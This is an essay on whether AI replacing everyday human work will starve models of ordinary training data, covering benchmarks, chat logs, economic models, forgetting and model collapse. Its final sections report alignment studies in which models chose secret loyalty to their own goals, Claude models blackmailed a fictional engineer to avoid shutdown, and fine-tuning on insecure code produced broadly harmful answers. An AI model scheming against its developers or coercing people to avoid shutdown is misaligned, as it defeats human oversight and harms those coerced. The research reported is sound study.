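Work for the remaining generalists can also end suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, stopped a project for Meta that had thousands of contractors and offered many of them similar work at a lower rate. Projects like this supply data in bursts, whereas a forum such as Stack Overflow kept collecting answers about a programming language as it changed, whether or not any company was paying.

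Ansari and colleagues explain the differences in pay by scarcity. Standard labelling draws on a huge global supply of workers, so its price stays close to what they could earn elsewhere. Few people can judge a merger model or an unusual diagnosis, so they can charge more, especially if a weakness in that area holds back the whole system. The explanation fits the market so far. It also implies that pay is high where skilled people are scarce and models are weak, which is not the same as where people write much less than they used to.

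### Which occupations the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers some evidence about which work gets attention. It matches the prompts in 29 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, to the US Department of Labor's list of 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. A language model did the matching, and Mercor checked part of its work against human experts' judgement. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it.

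By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and the gaps are uneven. Only 208 occupations have any covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
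| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a large total wage bill. They cover much of what lawyers do but almost nothing that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI can affect all three jobs to a similar extent. A developer looking for the largest market would reasonably start with lawyers. If AI later takes over the secretaries' work, it's possible that nobody will have bought examples of how people did it.

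The map is limited as evidence about training data because it covers only public benchmarks and Mercor's own, while developers have private tests and buy data they never disclose. Mercor also sells the kind of work that would fill the gaps, so it benefits if buyers believe the gaps are large. It does warn that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, and that capping the number of benchmarks per job family lowers the figures for software in particular.

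The choice of benchmarks matters most for ordinary tasks. Mercor left out saturated benchmarks, where leading models already do about as well as the test can measure, so many of the missing tasks may be ones that older tests covered until models mastered them. The map is a fairly good guide to what interests buyers now, but a poor one to how much testing has ever been done. Tasks that models have mastered disappear from the map, much as they disappear from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow.

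### Everyday questions in private chats

People still have everyday problems, and many now describe them to a chatbot. A bookkeeper might paste in an unpaid invoice, ask for a reminder, then write: "Make it friendlier, she's been with us for years and her husband has just died." An archive of sent reminders would contain only the friendly letter, while the chat also contains the reason for it, which is probably more useful for training.

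Chat logs are the strongest reason to doubt that AI developers will stop learning about ordinary life. The company that runs a chatbot can see which everyday tasks people bring to it, how they phrase them, which details they think matter and what they correct. A billion users would produce far more of this information than any forum did, and people ask about a new product or tax rule as soon as it appears.

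Chat logs mostly lack a human answer. When a bookkeeper asks a model to write a reminder to a customer and then says nothing more, the reminder may have been excellent or just good enough, or the bookkeeper may have given up and phoned the customer. On Stack Overflow, a second programmer could point out that an accepted answer was wrong, but the only reader of a private chat is usually someone who asked because they didn't know. Users' corrections help most when they know the task well, and newcomers who have always left it to AI may not know it well enough.

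An AI developer can work around this problem when the outcome is visible. If a programmer runs the chatbot's code and pastes back the error, the next message shows that the answer failed. But if someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a sister, the outcome may never be recorded.

Access also narrowed when questions moved from Stack Overflow to chatbots, because anyone could train on the public posts but only a few companies hold the chats. The terms that the large American developers had published by late 2025 generally let them train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, and excluded business accounts by default. A developer may not train on everything its terms permit. A bookkeeper's chats at work are likely to be out of reach if the employer pays for the account, while questions about holiday plans from a personal account are generally available. Outsiders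 depend on small public collections such as WildChat, which was collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations.

### Will people always have to maintain AI?

Ansari and colleagues give a formal reason to expect that developers will never stop paying for human data. In their model, people either produce goods and services or do data work, such as evaluating answers and handling exceptions. Data work adds to a stock of AI capability, k, which makes everyone else more productive. Each year a share δ (delta) of that stock is lost as software, rules and customers' wishes change:

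k next year = (1 − δ) × k + η × L

L is the labour that goes into data work, and η (eta) is how much capability a unit of it creates. Like the stock of general knowledge in Kallel and El Louadi's equation, k settles where additions equal losses, here at ηL/δ. Workers can choose either kind of work, so both must pay the same. An extra unit of capability is worth what it adds to yearly output divided by r + δ, where r is the rate at which people discount the future, because its benefits come later and also wear off. Setting the two wages equal gives the long-run share of labour in data work:

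s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which productivity rises when capability grows by 1%, and α (alpha) is capital's share in production. The efficiency of data workers, η, cancels out. If better tools made each annotator ten times as productive, the economy in the model would keep the same number of annotators and maintain ten times as much capability.

At the midpoints of the ranges in the paper, γ is 0.05, δ is 0.165, α is 0.365 and r is 0.04. The numerator is 0.05 × 0.165 = 0.00825. The other term in the denominator is 0.635 × 0.205 = 0.130, so the share is 0.00825 / 0.138, or about 6%. Ansari and colleagues also drew 200,000 random combinations from their ranges and got an average of 5.85%. Their headline estimate of 5–7% is more precise than these draws support, since 37% of them gave less than 5% and the middle 80% ran from 3.1% to 8.5%.

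Changing one value at a time shows what the estimate depends on.

| Change from the midpoints | Share of labour in data work |
|---|---|
| No decay (δ = 0) | 0% |
| Very slow decay (δ = 0.01) | 1.6% |
| Slowest decay in the paper's range (δ = 0.08) | 5.0% |
| Fastest decay in the paper's range (δ = 0.25) | 6.4% |
| Capability matters little (γ = 0.02) | 2.5% |
| Capability matters more (γ = 0.08) | 9.2% |

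Without decay, nobody does data work in the long run. But once decay is moderate, its exact speed matters much less than γ. Ansari and colleagues chose the range for γ as a cautious guess rather than estimating it, so the 6% illustrates what the model can produce and is not a forecast of the share of workers who will end up training AI.

Some decay is hard to deny, since tax rules and refund policies change. The assumption that only human labour can repair the damage is weaker. The equation for k has no term for anything that machines might add, so a permanent role for people follows almost automatically. The formula for output also contributes to this result, because an economy without any AI capability would produce nothing, so it would never be worth letting capability run out.

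If machines instead restore some capability on their own each year, the human share falls. At the midpoint values, it reaches zero once machines restore as much each year as about 6.3% of the workforce could, even though capability decays as fast as before. If they restore half that much, the human share is about 3%.

Machines can probably restore more for some tasks than for others. When a software library changes, an agent can read the new manual, run the functions and find out which ones work. Chang and colleagues' recipe, with 9 million examples and no new human annotation, shows how much developers can already do without new human labour. But an agent can't discover by experiment that a company now wants its reminders to sound warmer. Someone has to decide that and tell the agent. The need for people may last longest where the right answer depends on what people want, though a sentence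 of instruction may be enough in those cases.

The extended version of the model covers which tasks get the labour, and this matters more for the mix of training data. Ansari and colleagues divide capability into families of tasks, each with its own stock and decay. They expect data work to move toward new families and those with low stock. This follows if the families depend on one another, so that one weak ability holds back the rest. The parameter ρ sets how well families can substitute for each other. In one version of their formula, with ρ at 0.5, an extra unit of capability is worth twice as much in a family with a quarter of another's stock. At ρ = −1, where a weak link does much more harm, it is worth 16 times as much.

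This is close to a prediction that purchased data will be skewed toward what AI does badly. The model also predicts that established task families will keep receiving some labour as long as they decay. For example, if the rules for invoices change, somebody will pay for new invoices. Ordinary tasks whose answers change would therefore still get new data, though probably much less than people produced when they did those tasks themselves.

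The theory also suits its first author's business. Ali Ansari founded micro1, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, and the paper refers to "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates. This is a reason to look closely at the choices that favour a permanent market, such as leaving out repair by machines, but it doesn't undermine the algebra, which readers can check for themselves.

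### What buyers would have to notice

An optimist could accept all of this and still expect the market to fill any harmful gap. If models began to fail at ordinary tasks, developers would pay for examples of people doing them. Meta's programme and the filmed kitchens support this view. In both cases, companies noticed that machines were bad at something everyday and went to considerable trouble to record people doing it. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since footage costs two dollars an hour and AI budgets are large.

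The difficulty is noticing a gap in the training data. Some failures are obvious, such as when a robot drops a plate or an agent can't finish its task because it can't open a menu. Others are harder to see. When a court changes how it wants parties to word a routine notice, legal secretaries learn this from colleagues and from documents the court sends back. If AI now drafts the notices, it may keep using the old wording until the court rejects enough of them for a law firm to complain. The developer can then buy corrected examples to close the gap, but only after some delay and some harm to the people whose notices the court rejected.

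An old benchmark wouldn't have caught the problem, because its answer key contains the wording from before the change, so a model would get full marks for the outdated notice. Developers can easily rerun tests that their models passed years ago, which would reveal a model that had forgotten something. But to detect outdated wording, someone has to write a new test for a task that everybody considers solved, in an occupation that Mercor's map shows almost no one testing.

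Some failures would never lead anyone to reject a document. The reminders a chatbot writes might become slightly colder than the ones people wrote, or it might suggest a lawyer a little too soon in a dispute between neighbours. Each user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so the developer receives no complaint. A buyer could pay people to write a thousand letters to neighbours and compare them with the model's, at modest cost, but would first have to suspect that the difference mattered and then find a way to score it. Buyers are most likely to replace lost human work where failures are visible and a rubric can measure them, and least likely to do so where people would disagree about what makes a good answer.

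## Whether models would lose ordinary competence

Developers need to replace lost text about ordinary tasks only if models get worse without it. Ordinary competence means doing common tasks as a sensible person would, without detailed instructions. Examples include declining a wedding invitation without giving offence, or writing an invoice with a due date and the tax on its own line. It also includes inferring details the request leaves out. Someone who asks to move a meeting to Thursday usually wants it at the same time of day and wants the other attendees told.

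Current models do all of this well. A later model might do it worse because it saw too few examples, because further training overwrote what it had learned, or because its examples were out of date. The evidence differs for each cause.

### Text has always left out the obvious

The old human record was never a fair sample of everyday life. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared how often people write about things with how often they happen, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes.

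This is called reporting bias. People leave out what their listeners already know, so they mention a pencil's color when it is blue but not when it is yellow.

Models have therefore always had to learn ordinary facts from text that rarely states them, and they have partly succeeded. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models could generalise well enough to better estimate the plausibility of events that are common but rarely mentioned. But the models also overestimated very rare events, which amplified the bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone.

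One reason may be that a record full of exceptions would still contain some information about what normally happens. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, if a company tells its chatbot not to mention legal action to a customer who is two days late on a payment, a reader can infer that early reminders are normally friendly.

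Reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary, mainly affects what people choose to tell each other. People wrote reminders, meeting notes and product descriptions because they needed them, however dull the subject, and AI is now taking over this kind of writing. A model may be able to infer from a passing remark that glasses break, but it can't learn what a complete invoice looks like from a complaint about an odd one.

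### Reasons to expect a loss, and reasons not to

The simplest reason for concern is a shortage of new examples, but this would mostly affect new tasks, because examples of older tasks would still be in the archive.

The order of training is more worrying. The later stages often concentrate on tasks models still do badly, as in the Amazon recipe described earlier. If new human data did the same, ordinary tasks could be missing from everything a model learns after pretraining. Some of the examples of ordinary tasks in the pretraining data will also become wrong as laws, software and manners change.

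A model that writes good invoices can write a million more to train its successor at little cost. The labour market also provides a rough correction. If AI became bad at invoices, people would take the work back and produce new human examples. This works only if people notice the decline and some of them remember how to do the task.

A record of human work weighted toward tasks AI does badly might be good for training. Researchers deliberately create this kind of imbalance in a method called active learning.

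### Asking for the hard cases

Active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, and people label the ones expected to improve the model most. These are usually the cases that are hardest for the model. Doctors' time is expensive, for example, so it makes sense to have them label the scans a model classifies with low confidence and skip more of the obvious ones.

The drawback is that the labelled cases no longer represent the whole pool. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices, of which 900 are routine and 100 are unusual. Its model gets 2% of the routine ones wrong and 30% of the unusual ones, so its true error rate is 4.8%. An accountant checks 100 invoices and chooses 80 unusual ones because they are more informative. The error rate in this sample is 24.4%, about five times the true rate.

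Reweighting fixes the estimate:

weight of a case = its group's share of all cases / its group's share of checked cases

Routine invoices are 90% of all invoices but 20% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 4.5. Unusual invoices are 10% of all invoices but 80% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.125. The weighted error rate is again 4.8% (0.2 × 4.5 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.125 × 30%).

In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) adjusted these weights to account for each case being labelled at most once. They proved that the adjusted weights remove the bias as long as every case in the pool has some chance of selection. If a group has no chance, the estimate is wrong by exactly what that group would have contributed. In the example, checking only unusual invoices and weighting them correctly gives 3%, because the other 1.8 points came from routine invoices.

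Very small samples are almost as bad. If the accountant checks 99 unusual invoices and one routine one, the routine one has a weight of 90. The estimated error rate is about 3% if the model got that invoice right and 93% if it got it wrong. Reweighting could therefore help a developer only if the new data contains at least a modest amount of ordinary text.

A developer would also need to know the weights. In active learning the selection probabilities are recorded, but nobody records how likely people are to keep writing about a task. A company with a chatbot could at least use its users' requests to estimate how common each task is.

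Reweighting may not even be desirable for training, as opposed to measuring errors. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped when they fitted straight lines to data, because a few odd points can pull the whole line away from the rest. It slightly hurt a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel out without reweighting. Flexible models fit their training examples too closely, which makes the measured error too low, while a sample full of hard cases makes it too high.

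This counts against the argument for harm, since neural networks seem to tolerate some skew toward hard cases in their training data. But the networks in these experiments learned from small samples in which every kind of digit could still appear. Active learning also selects cases that are hard for the current model, so it would select routine invoices once the model began to fail at them.

### Training on hard problems and testing on easy ones

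Training data skewed toward hard tasks would do little harm if skill at those tasks carried over fully to easy ones. Researchers have studied whether skill carries over from hard tasks to easy ones and from easy tasks to hard ones, and their results conflict.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model gains on hard questions from easy examples. They measured this as a share of what it gains from hard examples:

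share recovered = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

Hase and colleagues found that training a model on easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain on hard questions that came from training it on hard examples. For instance, if a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain. The result held on four sets of questions, from primary-school science to university physics. The researchers suggest that the examples mostly draw out what the model already learned in pretraining, so their difficulty hardly matters. If that is right, hard examples might draw out ordinary skills just as well, but the researchers did not test this.

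Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested both directions and were much less optimistic. They pointed out that what people find hard is a poor guide to what models find hard, so they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models. They used a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

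Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and β (beta) is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six question sets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped models most on questions about as difficult as the ones they trained on, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On one set of reasoning problems, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on easy ones than before this training. A record of human work skewed toward tasks AI does badly might produce the same pattern. Difficulty for models is the right measure here because the tasks in that record would be ones that models find hard.

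The training sets were small, though. A tenth of the science set is 117 questions, which the models went through five times. Such narrow training can harm a model regardless of how difficult the questions are. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate answers to school maths problems, and its score on similar problems fell from 88% to 20%. When the answers included worked reasoning, it fell only to 75%. Narrow training can't fully explain Kordi and colleagues' results, because their models did better on difficulty levels close to the training level than on distant ones, but it may explain why some scores fell below where they started.

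The training method also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on maths problems from the hardest of five levels, then tested them on all five.

| Level of test problem | 7-billion model, before | After | 3-billion model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
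| 4 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 50.0% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% |

Neither model's score on easy problems fell. Both models could already do the easiest problems, so this mostly shows that they kept a skill they had, though Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that learning hard problems also teaches the easy ones. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with only 40 problems per level. The researchers also picked the version of each trained model that scored best on this same test, which somewhat inflates the "after" columns.

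Two less direct results suggest caution about training on hard examples alone. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a maths model did best across all test questions after training on easy and hard problems together. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes a model that learned to classify photographs from hard examples only. Its accuracy rose by 7% on similar photographs but fell by 14% on pictures in different styles. Training on examples of medium difficulty raised accuracy on the photographs without this drop. The pictures in the second test were unfamiliar rather than easy, so the result is about flexibility more than ordinary competence.

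These experiments start with a model that has already learned from the whole web, then finish its training on a narrow set of tasks, usually maths or exam questions. None of them removes ordinary text from pretraining. They are evidence about the later stages of training, where a skewed supply of demonstrations would have its effect.

### Forgetting, and how to prevent it

The closest imitation of the skew is an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network on a set with many more of some digits than others. In their main test, the most common digit made up about 41% of this set and the rarest under 3%. They then continued training the network with reinforcement learning on a set dominated by the rare digits. The first set corresponds to the old archive, and the second to a new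 record full of AI-resistant tasks.

The network's coverage, the share of pictures it got right at least once in several attempts, improved at first. It declined with longer training because the network got steadily worse at the common digits. Training on hard cases eventually reduced ordinary skill, but in a network that was no longer trained on most of its old examples.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 3 billion parameters. After 512 steps of training on maths problems that were hard for it, the model's coverage on a standard test was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% before. Training on easy problems instead lowered coverage to 92.5%. Moderate training on hard problems therefore did no harm, but when they continued training on hard problems alone to 2,048 steps, the model began to fail easy problems it had previously solved, although it kept solving more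 of those that had been beyond it.

A model can forget skills even if the developer never changes the set of training problems. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from, so the problem effectively drops out of training, much as a task that AI does well drops out of people's work.

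In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by recording, for each problem, the best success rate a model had reached and how far it had since fallen. Counting each problem at its best, a model with 8 billion parameters gained 28.2 points on maths problems, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end of training, leaving a net gain of 10.7. The disappearance of mastered problems from training is not the only cause, because similar forgetting occurred in a related experiment that kept those problems in.

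They then had the model practise some of its own earlier correct answers alongside the new problems, a method called replay. Its peak gain was smaller, at 22.1 points, but it lost only 4.5 and finished 6.9 points ahead of the model trained without replay. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight tests. The exception was a puzzle on which ordinary training had stalled so early that there was little to forget. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) proposes much the same remedy, a periodic review of problems the model has mastered.

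The order of training data also matters. Shen and colleagues collected correct answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them to train two copies of a model, one in the original order and one in random order. For one model, the score on programming problems fell 12.4 points from its best with the original order and 4.3 points with the random order. A developer with a large archive and a skewed supply of new text would probably do better to mix the two than to train on the archive first and the new text last.

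These remedies take little effort, and replay needs no new human work. They make permanent forgetting unlikely for any skill that a developer thinks to protect. However, replay depends on knowing which earlier answers were right. In these experiments a program checked them, but no program can reliably check whether a refusal was polite. Another limitation is that the experiments cover puzzles, maths and code, whose right answers stay the same.

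### When the right answer changes

Old examples can mislead a model once they are out of date. Gordon and Van Durme noted that a system that relied on the most common statement on the web would have kept naming George Bush as president after Barack Obama took over. New text corrected that error quickly because people write a lot about presidents. They write much less about the wording of a routine court notice, and would write even less if AI drafted the notices.

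Suppose people published 100 pages a year about such a notice for ten years, and then the court changed the wording. At the old rate, pages with the new wording would equal the 1,000 old ones in number after ten years. If people published only 10 pages a year after the change, it would take 100 years.

This overstates the problem, because a model doesn't simply count pages. It can learn from dates which wording is newer, and a chatbot that searches the web can read the court's own rule. The developer can also give recent pages more weight. But if ten pages have to stand in for a thousand, a mistake in one of them counts a hundred times, which is the same difficulty as with the single routine invoice.

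Replay can make this worse, because training on last year's correct answers preserves last year's wording. To keep a model competent and current, a developer has to know which of the model's old answers are still correct, and experiments on maths can't show how hard that is.

Synthetic text can largely make up for a shortage of human examples, but only when a change in practice is announced. Developers already have models rephrase web pages for pretraining, so that one page yields several versions in different styles. Plain rephrasing would copy the old wording into all of them, but if the court publishes its new rule, a model can rewrite all 1,000 old pages to follow it. Nobody issues a rule when customers start to find a certain kind of apology insincere, so a model would have to learn that from what people write and how they react.

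Models are therefore most likely to lose ordinary competence at tasks where the right answer changes gradually, few people write about the change, and no test would catch an outdated answer.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

The more a developer relies on synthetic text, the more model collapse matters. Shumailov and co-authors showed it in the best-known early experiments, and Gerstgrasser and co-authors later avoided it by adding synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it.

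If each generation of models produces text that replaces the previous training set, no human text is left after the first round. If each generation instead adds as much text as the original set contained, all the human text remains, and it still makes up a ninth of the total after eight rounds. The second case is more realistic because developers have no reason to delete their archives.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether having many different models helps. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it among the copies as training data for the next round. They measured quality by how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

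A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the human text, but it soon deteriorated. Over ten rounds, four models gave the best average result. Sixteen models, each with a sixteenth of the data, started badly and then improved. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output but can still learn from a different model's. With somewhat larger models, the best number of models rose from 4 to 16. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but over many rounds several models still did better than one.

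For ordinary tasks, this suggests that developers should be wary of generating all their synthetic reminders and invoices with one model. It is unclear how far the result applies to current systems, because the models had at most 350 million parameters and differed only in which slice of Wikipedia they were trained on. Commercial models are trained on much the same web data, so a pool of their outputs might be less varied than one would expect from the number of companies. Hodel and West also kept the mix of subjects fixed, so their experiment tests whether synthetic text degrades with repeated use, not whether it can make up for missing tasks.

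### Whether society ends up worse off

People might still gain from AI even if its work gets worse, because it saves them effort. Baumann and colleagues built a model to weigh these two effects. In the model, pairs of people make something together and share the benefit. Each person can do their part, leave it undone or hand it to AI. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but the quality of AI's work falls as more people use it.

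In their example of a task that people would do even without AI and on which AI deteriorates strongly, human effort costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. A person's contribution is worth 2.25 to each partner, so without AI everyone ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5.

At first, an AI contribution is worth as much as a human one, so people switch to AI to save 0.5 in effort. Its value drops as more people switch, and once half the population uses AI, an AI contribution is worth only 1.75 to each partner. A user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in benefit, so nobody else has a reason to switch. The user's partner also loses 0.5, without saving any effort. Everyone's average falls to 2.25, 10% less than before AI existed.

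Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would do the task without AI and some still do it by hand afterwards. With a linear decline in quality, the change in average welfare works out as:

change = −2 × (saving in effort)² / m

Here m measures how quickly AI deteriorates with use. Faster deterioration makes the loss smaller because fewer people switch. But if AI deteriorates slowly enough, everyone uses it and gains. At m = 0.4, for instance, average welfare rises by 0.1. For tasks people would otherwise skip, such as transcribing a meeting, AI improves welfare in the model however quickly it deteriorates, provided it is worth using at all.

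The result therefore depends on m, which nobody has measured. Baumann and colleagues assume that quality depends only on how many people use AI now, so their model has no archive that could maintain quality. For instructions on how to exit Vim, m is probably close to zero. Baumann and colleagues expect m to be high for poetry, fiction and journalism, where AI's output returns to the training data and culture keeps changing.

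Cao argues that deep human work will disappear before ordinary work does, because buyers who can't easily tell it from an imitation pay an average price for both. If careful work is worth 10, an imitation is worth 6 and half of what is on offer is careful, the price is 8. Anyone whose careful work costs 9 to produce then stops producing it. If that reduces the careful share to a quarter, the price falls to 7 and more people leave. The human record would then contain a smaller share of difficult work, so models would keep their ordinary competence but run short of material on harder tasks. Cao supports the argument with examples from publishing, law and online platforms but doesn't test it. It may fit markets for finished work better than it fits forums, where people ask for help because AI couldn't solve their problem.

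### The experiment nobody has described

Only the digit experiment shifts training from common cases to rare ones between one stage and the next, which is the central feature of the skew. The work on easy and hard questions varies the data used in the last round of training for an already trained model, and the work on collapse varies who wrote the text. A direct test would have to change the mix of tasks in new human text while leaving the archive unchanged.

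A research group could do this with small models and a public collection of dated text, such as the one behind Olmo 3. It would sort the text by task and choose a cutoff date. Every model would train on the same archive from before the cutoff, and the text from after it would come in several versions:

- the original mix of tasks
- the same amount of text, with nine-tenths of the ordinary material replaced by text on AI-resistant tasks
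- a smaller amount, with the same ordinary material removed and nothing put in its place
- the smaller amount plus synthetic text on ordinary tasks
- the smaller amount plus a few thousand new examples written by people

The second and third versions would separate the effect of skew from that of volume, and the last two would show what it takes to repair the damage.

The test should consist of ordinary tasks, half of which have right answers that changed after the cutoff. Judges would need to score tone and sensible defaults as well as facts. If the models trained on skewed text did worse only on tasks whose answers had changed, the archive would be enough for the rest, and developers could concentrate on keeping a limited set of examples up to date. Worse results on tasks whose answers had not changed would be more alarming, because they would mean that old text is not enough even where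 it is still correct. If a few thousand human examples closed the gap, a developer that knew which examples to buy could make up for the loss of ordinary text at little expense.

Sorting real text by task and author would be the hardest part. In a cheaper trial, researchers could avoid it by inventing a country with its own rules for invoices, complaints and public notices, and changing half of the rules at the cutoff. They would then know the right answer to every question, and no model could have learned it from anywhere else.

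## What ordinary text teaches about values

Writing a good payment reminder takes some moral judgement, for example about how much patience a late payer deserves and when a threat is fair. A model can learn about values from text in three ways. People state what is right, for example in laws, sermons and advice columns. They also leave examples of treating each other well or badly, usually in text written for some other purpose. A large collection of these examples also gives a sense of how common each kind of conduct is, such as how often customers lie.

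If the human record no longer included ordinary work, examples of routine decency at work would decline the most and statements about values the least. People would still argue about right and wrong, and the disputes left to lawyers and managers would add to those arguments. A model's estimate of what is common could become wrong, because the cases that still reached people would be unusual.

### A thousand dull exchanges and one essay

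Suppose a developer has to choose between a thousand customer-service exchanges and one thoughtful essay on patience as training data. In a typical exchange, a customer types the wrong order number for the third time and an employee politely asks for it again. The essayist explains why patience is worth having and how it differs from giving in.

The essay could help more in a situation unlike any of the exchanges, because its reasons can still apply there. But the exchanges show patience in practice: how an employee words the third request, how long people wait before calling a manager, and how rarely a customer turns out to be dishonest. They are imperfect examples, since employers require politeness and often script it.

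Essayists are also unreliable about how common patience is. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people how much others valued being kind, honest, nice and good, now and about 100 years ago. On a seven-point scale, participants rated people of the past 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on average. Yet in surveys repeated over decades, people's ratings of their own contemporaries have stayed fairly stable. An essay on patience might well begin by lamenting that people used to be more patient, and a model would need ordinary exchanges to learn otherwise.

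Models already misjudge how widely people share moral views. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' judgements with international surveys. The models understated how much countries disagree and rated most topics as more acceptable than people did.

### Changing how text portrays AI

Experiments show that training text can affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. They varied only the text about AI. They removed most of it for one model and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, for two others. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one of these two models and well in those added for the other.

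They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned because it goes against what the people responsible for the system intend. The added documents covered situations like those in about 2,700 of the scenarios, but not those in the other 1,500.

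| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good conduct had by far the largest effect, including on questions that the documents did not cover.

Later training removed only part of this benefit. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with unchanged text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good conduct. The harm from added bad conduct did not last, and the model trained on it did better after later training than the one with unchanged text. These are small models choosing between two written options, and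 the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each.

The good examples also worked when they were added only at the very end of pretraining. Half a billion tokens of them added then led to 15.2% misaligned choices after later training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much was spread throughout pretraining. If text about everyday courtesy works the same way, developers could make up for a shortage late in pretraining with relatively little text.

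Research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that pretraining text matters most in situations that safety training hardly covers. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to safety training that consisted mostly of chat and included little about models acting on their own. Without that training, they argue, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

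Many of the stories showed an AI staying calm or kindly setting a boundary in an ordinary difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories of this kind to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This is some of the closest evidence that text about everyday decency affects conduct in extreme situations. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on emotional health matters, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect. Models wrote the stories, so a developer who notices that such text is missing can produce more.

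### When narrow training has broad effects

Bad conduct can also spread beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025 Betley and co-authors gave finished models further training, called fine-tuning, on code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original rates of harmful answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and co-authors presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent motive mattered more than the code itself.

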